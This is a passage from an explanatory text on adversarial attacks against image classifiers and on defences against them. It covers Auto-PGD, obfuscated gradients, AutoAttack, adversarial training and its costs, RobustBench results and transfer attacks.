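This loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the model makes a mistake. On the four-pixel image, its gradient is the dog weights minus the cat weights, (−2, 1, −3, 2). Multiplying the logits by 40 multiplies the gradient by 40 without changing its signs. High confidence no longer hides the gradient, but the loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide it again.

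Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes that dependence by dividing by another difference of logits:

DLR = (highest wrong logit − true logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the four-pixel image, this ratio is (2 − 3)/(3 − 0), or −1/3. After the rescaling, it is (80 − 120)/(120 − 0), which is also −1/3. The ratio is between −1 and 0 when the model labels the image correctly and positive when it labels the image incorrectly.

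A targeted attack replaces the highest wrong-class logit with the target's logit. If the target is the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would then be equal and the loss would stay at −1. To avoid this, the targeted version replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, using both ordinary PGD and their own version, Auto-PGD. The table gives the models' average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The PGD column uses momentum and a step size of ε/4, which did best most often among the six settings they tried.

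| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and changing the step rule lowered it by 1 to 2 points. The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but the margin loss did up to 21% worse than the DLR loss on some models and never more than 5% better. For models trained to resist L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

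### Auto-PGD's rule for the step size

A badly chosen step size can also make PGD miss an error, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's network-traffic experiment, where the steps were too short to use the full epsilon budget. Auto-PGD chooses the step size during the run, so the evaluator sets only the number of steps.

It starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed box, and reconsiders at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

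- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. Each move also carries over a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

FGSM and PGD with a fixed step of 0.1 both failed on the earlier one-direction example, which has a margin of 0.5 − 20u + 160u² and a budget of 0.1. The table follows Auto-PGD on this example for 100 steps, with momentum left out to keep the arithmetic simple.

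| Steps | Step size | Values of u visited | Lowest margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 0.2 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 23–41 | 0.1 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 42–57 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 58–70 | 0.025 | 0.075 and 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 71–80 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 | −0.125 |
| 81–100 | 0.00625, halved again after steps 87, 93 and 99 | 0.0625 | −0.125 |

At most half the steps between any two checkpoints raise the loss, so the step size halves at each checkpoint. The model makes its first mistake at step 42. At step 71 the search reaches the exact minimum, 0.0625, which PGD with a step of 0.02 could only approach. The slope there is zero, so the later halvings have no effect.

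A large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack was strong. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes on two pairs of adversarially trained models, for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off early at all but the smallest step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every number of steps from 25 to 1,000.

Across the 43 models, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 with cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR loss. Where Auto-PGD lost, the best PGD version usually had a fixed step of 2ε, an extreme choice that helps mainly when a defence masks its gradients.

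### Defences that break the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design inevitably causes gradient masking. They found three ways designers had broken the gradient and devised an attack for each.

Some defences include an operation with no useful derivative. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can keep the rounding on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, treat it as if it returned its input unchanged. More generally, the attacker can replace such an operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only.

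Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the approximation on the forward pass too would be simpler, but that version did not work at all against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be of little use for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over several random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). With 20 draws per step, a 100-step attack needs 2,000 gradients for each image.

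A third group runs the image through a long optimisation loop, for instance to replace it with the most similar image that a generator can produce. Backpropagating through the loop's many steps makes the gradients shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the budgets that the defences' designers had chosen, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, and two more fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues reported that the principle behind this defence also has 0% accuracy, but that imperfections in practice made the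 theoretically best attack fail.

Some of the seven came with adversarial training as an optional extra, and these figures are for the defence alone.

The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget. The attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network sometimes succeeded, as they should when gradients are informative, but they did not contradict the published claims.

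In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, even though the designers had already tried attacks tailored to their own models. These failures reflect an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues point out: a designer has to show that no attack can work, while a single working attack refutes the defence.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein argue that published guidelines are not enough, because even papers that try to follow them can get the evaluation wrong. They designed AutoAttack to run without tuning for each defence. It combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

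| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the true label's loss within the budget | One run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Moves towards chosen wrong labels | Nine targets, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label | Nine targets, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and reads only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

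AutoAttack's four attacks fail in different circumstances. The DLR loss still works when a model is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes, and Square Attack uses no gradient. The nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10, so AutoAttack gains the advantage that Gowal and colleagues found in trying each target separately.

Croce and Hein tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and a version that used slightly more compute did so in all but one. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. The size of these drops matters more than their number, since any attack stronger than the original will lower the reported figure a little.

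### Warning signs

A faulty attack often produces results that a sound one could not. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One step fools more images than many steps | The longer search is probably stuck at a poor local peak |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | An attacker who has the weights can do everything that one without them can |
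| An attack with no budget limit leaves some labels right | A large enough change can turn any image into any other |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses | A useful gradient should lead to errors that are common enough to hit by chance |
| A much larger budget barely helps the attack | A larger budget allows many more perturbations |

The rescaled four-pixel classifier shows two of these signs. Each FGSM step increases the lead of the label "cat", so a larger budget makes the attack less effective. Random sampling does better, because one of the 16 ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.15 gives the label "dog". On a real image, random sampling rarely finds an adversarial example, so its failure there is only weak evidence of robustness.

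Each sign points to a fault in the attack, but the cause may be the attack's settings rather than the model, as in Rajhans and Khawarev's experiment. Athalye and colleagues also warn that their list may not catch every case of masking. Pintor and colleagues check for a different fault by testing whether the loss is still rising near the end of a run.

A recent defence passes most of these checks but fails one. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a CIFAR-10 classifier from coupled oscillators that start in a random state, and trained it without any attacked images. Its clean accuracy is 86.81%, and they report the following results at ε = 8/255.

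| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, version for random models | 76.63% |
| Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

More steps lower the accuracy, and Square Attack fools the model on fewer images than the white-box attacks do, as expected. Habibi and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the gradients are informative, and call the opposite order a standard sign of gradient masking. But the last row has that opposite order, because an attacker with no access to the defended model fooled it on 6 percentage points more of the images than AutoAttack did with full access.

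Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack's figure is not a worst case and that a stronger tailored attack might lower it. The model's robust accuracy is in fact at most 70.59%, below the 71.29% they list for the best earlier defence of this kind. Without the special pretraining they added, the same type of network shows the normal order, with lower accuracy under AutoAttack (64.98%) than under the transferred perturbations (67.05%). The suspicious result therefore appears together with the claimed gain of almost 12 points.

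### Can software screen for masking?

Talluri proposes to check for gradient masking automatically before running expensive attacks. AUTO-ART raises a flag when at least two of three signals exceed a threshold: a large gap between white-box and black-box results, high sensitivity of the gradient to noise, and a quantity called FOSC, defined as the average L2 length of the loss's gradient at the test images:

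FOSC = average of ‖∂L/∂x‖₂, with a threshold of 0.1

The first signal is on the list of warning signs and is sound. FOSC is a poor choice for detecting the masking that confidence causes, because it flags large gradients and saturation makes gradients small. On the grey image, the original four-pixel classifier has a gradient of length 1.25 and exceeds the threshold, although FGSM works on it. The rescaled classifier, which FGSM fails on, has a gradient of length 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ and passes.

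Talluri reports FOSC for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Two of the models score above 0.1, at 0.11 and 0.14, and they have the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 60.27% and 43.21%. Among the other eight, FOSC also tends to rise as robust accuracy falls. A high FOSC may therefore only mean that a model is less robust, since the loss of less robust models changes faster around each image. To show gradient masking, Talluri would need to compare ordinary PGD with a stronger attack on the same models and find an unusually large gap in accuracy.

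The full screen caught 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, or 92%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%. Talluri doesn't identify the twelve, and chose the FOSC threshold to catch at least 92% of them, so the figure doesn't show how well the screen works on new cases. It also doesn't measure false alarms.

AUTO-ART's other screening measure, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), compares the distance between classes in the network's last hidden layer with the spread within each class, without running an attack. On the ten models, it produced nearly the same ranking as AutoAttack (Kendall correlation 0.82) in about a thirtieth of the time. That may help an evaluator decide which models to test first, but a ranking of ten models from one leaderboard can't show whether a new defence works.

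### PGD and AutoAttack on ImageNet

For models that don't mask their gradients, a long PGD run gives results fairly close to AutoAttack's. Reznik and colleagues report both for the 21 ImageNet models in their study of human categories, using ε = 4/255 and the same 1,000 images. Accuracy is lower under AutoAttack for every model, by 1.1 to 6.0 points and about 3 on average. The table shows six of the models.

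| Model | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (Chen and colleagues) | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 |
| XCiT-S12 | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem | 55.1% | 50.1% | 5.0 |
| Swin-L (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | 58.9% | 55.5% | 3.4 |
| ViT-B with a convolutional stem | 57.9% | 56.0% | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.1 |

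The choice of test changes the order of the first two models. WideResNet-50-2 leads XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD and trails it by 0.7 under AutoAttack. A difference of 0.7 points is only seven images, so another sample might put WideResNet-50-2 ahead again. Each model's drop from PGD to AutoAttack is more informative. WideResNet-50-2 classified 60 fewer images correctly under AutoAttack than under PGD, while XCiT-S12 classified only 29 fewer.

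Such reversals are rare among the 17 models that Reznik and colleagues took from RobustBench as an additional check. Only two of the 136 pairs change order, and the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.994. But they chose those models from the top of a ranking based on AutoAttack, so a model that looked robust only because it was tested with PGD would not have been included.

The results of the two tests can differ much more for defences outside that group. They were 9.7 points apart on Gonçalves and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with the A3 module.

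### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings can stop designers from choosing a weak attack, but they also prevent it from adapting to a defence with an unfamiliar weakness. A designer can also keep adjusting a model until its four attacks fail, and the final score is then weaker evidence that the model would resist a different attack.

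Talluri cites one such attack, Margin Decomposition, which did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets cases where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the search in a poor direction.

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients. If a defence includes rounding or another operation without a useful derivative, only Square Attack can work as intended, and it is limited to 5,000 queries. An evaluator who applied BPDA to the same defence could run all four as intended. The nine targets are also a small sample on ImageNet, fewer than 1% of the 999 wrong labels.

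The version for random models averages gradients over repeated draws, but it is weaker in another way because it uses only Auto-PGD with two losses and omits Square Attack and FAB. Habibi and colleagues' classifier scored 76.63% against this version.

The 71.29% they list for the best earlier defence comes from the same test. That defence uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean each image before classifying it. In a 2025 paper that Talluri summarises, Kassis and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of diffusion cleaning had used incorrect gradients and too few random draws. Once they corrected both problems, the defences' robustness collapsed, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

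## Does training on the attacks protect a model, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training, or training a model on inputs perturbed against its current weights, protects the model within the ε budget used in training, as long as the training attack is strong. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 74%. It takes several times as much computation as ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

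### Minimising the worst loss

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst allowed version of each image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: Σ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

where the sum runs over the training images. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attacker's fixed-budget problem. For each batch, the software first attacks the images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

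For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. If the four-pixel classifier had only the classes cat and dog, the worst perturbation would lower the grey image's margin from 1 to 1 − 8ε. The image's loss would be 0.31 in ordinary training. In adversarial training with ε = 0.15, its margin would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and its loss would be 0.80. To lower that loss, training has to increase the margin or shrink the weights that an attacker can exploit.

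On a deep network, FGSM and PGD only approximate the worst δ. The software treats the δ they find as fixed while it computes the gradient for the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if δ is the worst perturbation. If the attack finds a much weaker δ, training solves an easier problem than intended.

### One-step training on ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014, and two years later Kurakin and colleagues did the same on ImageNet, using an Inception v3 network and 50 machines. They replaced half the images in each batch with perturbed copies. Each copy had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, compared with 1 for a clean image, so the copies supplied 23% of the total weight. The attack that produced them took a single step towards the least likely class. Its ε varied at random from image to image, up to 16 out of 255, because networks trained at one fixed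 ε became robust only at that value.

The table compares top-1 accuracy with and without this training. All the attacks have a budget of 16.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps, away from the true class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

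The third row shows that nearly every image still has an adversarial example within the budget after the network is trained on the attacks. Even at ε = 2, the iterative attack reduced the hardened network's accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary network. In a one-step test, however, the hardened network appears almost immune, and training on the attacks lowered its clean accuracy by less than one point.

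FGSM training measures the loss only at the point that the single step reaches. Training can lower that loss by making the model classify the whole region around the image correctly, or by bending the loss surface so that the step lands on a correctly classified point. The loss surface in the earlier one-direction example bends this way, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 skips past the misclassified points and lands on a correctly classified one.

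### Label leaking

Some networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label, and a network can learn to recognise the perturbation. In a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM adds the same pattern to every image of one class and the opposite pattern to every image of the other. A more flexible network could then classify images by the pattern instead of their original content.

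They count a label as leaked if the model classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when the attack did not use it. They re-examined the MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented.

Aiming the step at an unlikely class prevents label leaking, as does using the model's own predicted label instead of the true one. Label leaking also disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. But preventing it doesn't make one-step training protect against iterative attacks. The network in the table above trained on a one-step attack that never used the true label, and it still failed against attacks with many steps.

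### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived one-step training by showing that FGSM is far more effective for training when it starts from a random point in the box. RobustBench lists the paper's CIFAR-10 network at 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger PGD-trained network.

They also described a sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well at first, then accuracy under PGD collapses towards zero, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training images). Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, stays high, so anyone who monitors only that will miss the collapse. To address this, they tested a few training images with PGD during training and stopped when accuracy fell.

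Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start only postpones the problem to larger budgets. They traced it to a loss of local linearity: after the collapse, the gradient at an image no longer resembles the gradient at nearby points, so a single long step is a poor attack. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss,

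1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η)

where η is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It discourages the network from bending its loss surface, but computing it makes each training step slower.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the failure at 16/255, twice the customary budget, where FGSM training with a random start collapsed in the ninth epoch. Lin links the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, perturbations that should have misled the classifier but didn't. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Adding a penalty that limits their number prevented the collapse.

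Lin's second explanation is that the network learns to rely on shortcuts that withstand the one-step attack but don't make the network robust. Perturbing the weights during training, by an amount adapted to each layer, disrupts these shortcuts. Both methods need about as much computation as one-step training. However, a network that avoids collapse may still be less robust than one trained with PGD, and a single step still approximates the inner problem less well as the budget grows.

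### PGD training and its computing cost

PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it is less likely than FGSM to miss errors when the loss surface curves. To do well in PGD training, a network must therefore remove most of the errors that a gradient search can reach.

This protection has lasted despite years of better attacks. The RobustBench version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scores only about two points lower under AutoAttack than they measured with 20-step PGD. PGD training has its own slower problem, robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images while declining on test images. The usual precaution is to keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under attack on held-out images.

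Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each batch. Training with K steps of PGD needs K + 1 of each, so a ten-step attack makes training take about 11 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 to 30 times.

A two-stage method called AdvXL reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. A long first stage uses small images and one attack step, and a short second stage uses full-sized images and three steps. On ImageNet, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112 cut computation by three quarters, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.0. Using three steps instead of one in the first stage did not improve robustness. In the second stage, it raised accuracy under PGD from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

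Weak training attacks can hold back a large model even at a budget of 4/255, where one-step training is less likely to collapse. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) trained three sizes of the XCiT network on ImageNet at this budget, and the largest was less accurate than the middle one under Auto-PGD. After a second step was added to its training attack, the largest reached 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.24% for the middle one.

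### The loss of clean accuracy

In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict no matter how well a model is trained. Their example, adapted here with made-up numbers, has two classes, +1 and −1. One input value matches the class 95% of the time. Another 900 values are almost pure noise, each with an average of 0.1 times the class and a standard deviation of 1.

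Averaging the 900 weak values gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can shift each value's average from +0.1 to −0.1, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. More data would not raise this limit, because the attacker can reverse most of the useful evidence.

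Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to choose a point on this tradeoff. They split robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right but that some allowed perturbation would change. RobustBench lists their network at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, which makes the clean error 15.1% and the boundary error 31.8%. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

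L(θ, x, y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f gives the class probabilities, and D measures how much the perturbation changes them. A larger β gives stable predictions more weight relative to correct ones.

Past a certain point, putting more weight on stability can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with several values of β, which sets that weight. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%.

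*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the most extensive measurement of how much clean accuracy is lost in making models robust. It compares 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The last two columns give the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Average clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture |
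|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 |

Comparing adversarially trained models with the best ordinary model overstates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model is CoCa, which was trained on far more images, so the gap also reflects differences in data and design. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but about half the matches are only approximate. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 L∞ gap grows slightly, to 7.9. The largest gap on CIFAR-10, almost 55 points, comes from a model with a provable guarantee and 44.73% clean accuracy, so it is weak evidence about ordinary adversarial training. Some chart captions in *VanillaBench*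 contradict the tables; according to one, no CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy.

The XCiT networks allow a cleaner comparison because the same researchers trained them both ways. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet was 80.36% to 82.65% with ordinary training and is 72.34% to 74.04% for the robust versions on RobustBench. Each network lost 8 to 9 points, or about a tenth of its correct answers. If the largest ordinary network failed on every attacked image, its robust version would make fewer errors overall once attackers supplied about 16% of the inputs.

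Adversarial training can reduce accuracy in ways that tests on clean images don't reveal. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model was 74.4% accurate, while three models trained against L∞ perturbations scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, but the training helps on average across their full set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur.

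### How much of the loss is avoidable?

Tsipras and colleagues' example shows that a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but not that the tradeoff is equally large for photographs. At the usual epsilon budgets, people with time to look can generally still recognise the picture, so it retains enough robust evidence for high accuracy. A trained network may lose accuracy because it has too little data to learn that evidence.

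Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this. They built a problem in which a model can reach high clean accuracy from one labelled example, but the number of examples it needs for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' experiments support the data explanation. They trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures from a diffusion model.

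| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The generated pictures raised both figures by about 17 points. Transformers need a lot of data, so another architecture would probably gain less. Moving from the base model trained for 2,000 epochs to the large model trained for 10,000 also raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. If an epoch here means 50,000 images, the 10,000-epoch run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI processors.

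Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that standard adversarial training also sacrifices some clean accuracy without gaining robustness. They selected training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on only these images barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. One plausible reason is that images this close to the decision boundary are almost impossible to defend at the full budget, so training on them at that budget only makes the boundary more complicated. The experiment used one small network on CIFAR-10.

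These results suggest that limited data and small models caused much of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. The gap is still large on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and nobody has shown that more data would close it.

### The best results so far

In spring 2026, a WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench on CIFAR-10, and a Swin-L transformer called MIMIR led on ImageNet. The leaderboard also includes MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy.

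| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

MIMIR leads the next ImageNet model by 0.12 percentage points, or six of the 5,000 test images, so the ranking at the top means little.

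*VanillaBench* names a different leader, MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. The operation replaces internal activations close to their average with the average itself. This creates flat regions where the derivative is zero and AutoAttack's gradient attacks work badly. Attacks that used BPDA to bypass the operation lowered the CIFAR-10 score. All four tests show the same pattern.

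| Test | Similar network without MeanSparse | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse seems to add 1.6 to 2.6 points in each test, but the better attack removes the whole gain. *VanillaBench* lists the ImageNet version at 62.12% because Bunzel used the AutoAttack figures.

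The leaderboard is also out of date. Bunzel notes that its newest model is from 2024, and at least two papers report higher scores than its leaders. Wu and colleagues' large transformer reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a billion-parameter AdvXL network trained on more than a billion images reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, over 11 points above MIMIR. Both results come from the models' own developers, and outside testers could still find a stronger attack. The scores are less likely to need a correction like MeanSparse's, because neither model adds a similar operation that would obviously mask gradients.

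Further gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be hard to get. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves showing how robust accuracy grows with model size and data, and the curves level off at about 90%. From a small study, they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbed images no longer clearly show their original class.

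## Do the attacks carry over to hidden models, photographs and image-and-text models?

FGSM and PGD need a model's weights, which most attackers don't have. Their perturbations can still fool models that the attacker has never seen, sometimes even after the image is printed and photographed with a phone. The attacks are usually less effective under these conditions, and those that work best against a known model often weaken the most.

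### Why a perturbation transfers

An attacker who lacks the hidden model's weights can compute a perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights they have, and submit the altered image to the hidden model. If the hidden model also misclassifies the image, the perturbation has transferred.

The four-pixel classifier can serve as a surrogate. Its weights for cat's lead over dog are (2, −1, 3, −2), so FGSM moves the pixels in the directions (−, +, −, +). Suppose a hidden model has weights (1, −2, 2, 1) for the same lead and gives cat a lead of 0.6 on the grey image. The first three weights have the same signs in both models, but the fourth has opposite signs. The transferred perturbation therefore lowers the hidden model's lead by (1 + 2 + 2 − 1)ε = 4ε, while an attack with the hidden model's own gradient would lower it by 6ε.

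The transferred perturbation changes the hidden model's answer once ε exceeds 0.15, compared with 0.1 for a perturbation made from the hidden model's own gradient. The surrogate's answer changes at 0.125, so an attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate fails won't fool the hidden model. If the two models' gradient signs disagreed on half or more of the hidden model's total weight, the perturbation would not lower the lead at any ε.

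Attacks often transfer between networks because networks tend to learn the same fragile features. In an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a new network learned to classify real photographs by training on perturbations made to fool another network. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one network is less likely to transfer.

### Strong on the surrogate, weak elsewhere

In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between four Inception networks for ImageNet, two of which share a design but started from different random weights. They attacked 1,000 images on each network with a budget of 16 out of 255, then tested the altered images on the other three.

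Their transfer rate is the share of images that the hidden network also gets wrong, among those the surrogate classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They also report the hidden network's error rate on all 1,000 images. The table averages both rates over the twelve pairs of networks.

| Attack | Errors on the surrogate | Transfer rate | Errors on the hidden network, all images |
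|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66% | 54% | 51% |
| Basic iterative method | 76% | 39% | 46% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 99.5% | 12% | 31% |

The order of the attacks reverses between the first column and the other two. The least-likely attack fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worst, even though any wrong answer counts as a success. An Inception v3 network gets about 22% of clean images wrong, so this attack adds only about 9 percentage points to the hidden network's error rate.

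Kurakin and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's weights. Each gradient after the first lets the attack exploit finer details of the surrogate's loss surface, which another network may not share.

The transfer rate also exaggerates FGSM's advantage over the basic iterative method. FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images, and those are probably the easiest to attack on any network. When all images are counted, FGSM's lead shrinks from 15 points to about 5.

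### Momentum

In 2018 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues proposed a way to keep the strength of an iterative attack without losing so much transfer. Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

Here gₜ is the gradient at the current point, and dividing by its L1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the previous total carries over into each step. With μ = 0 the method is the basic iterative method, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally.

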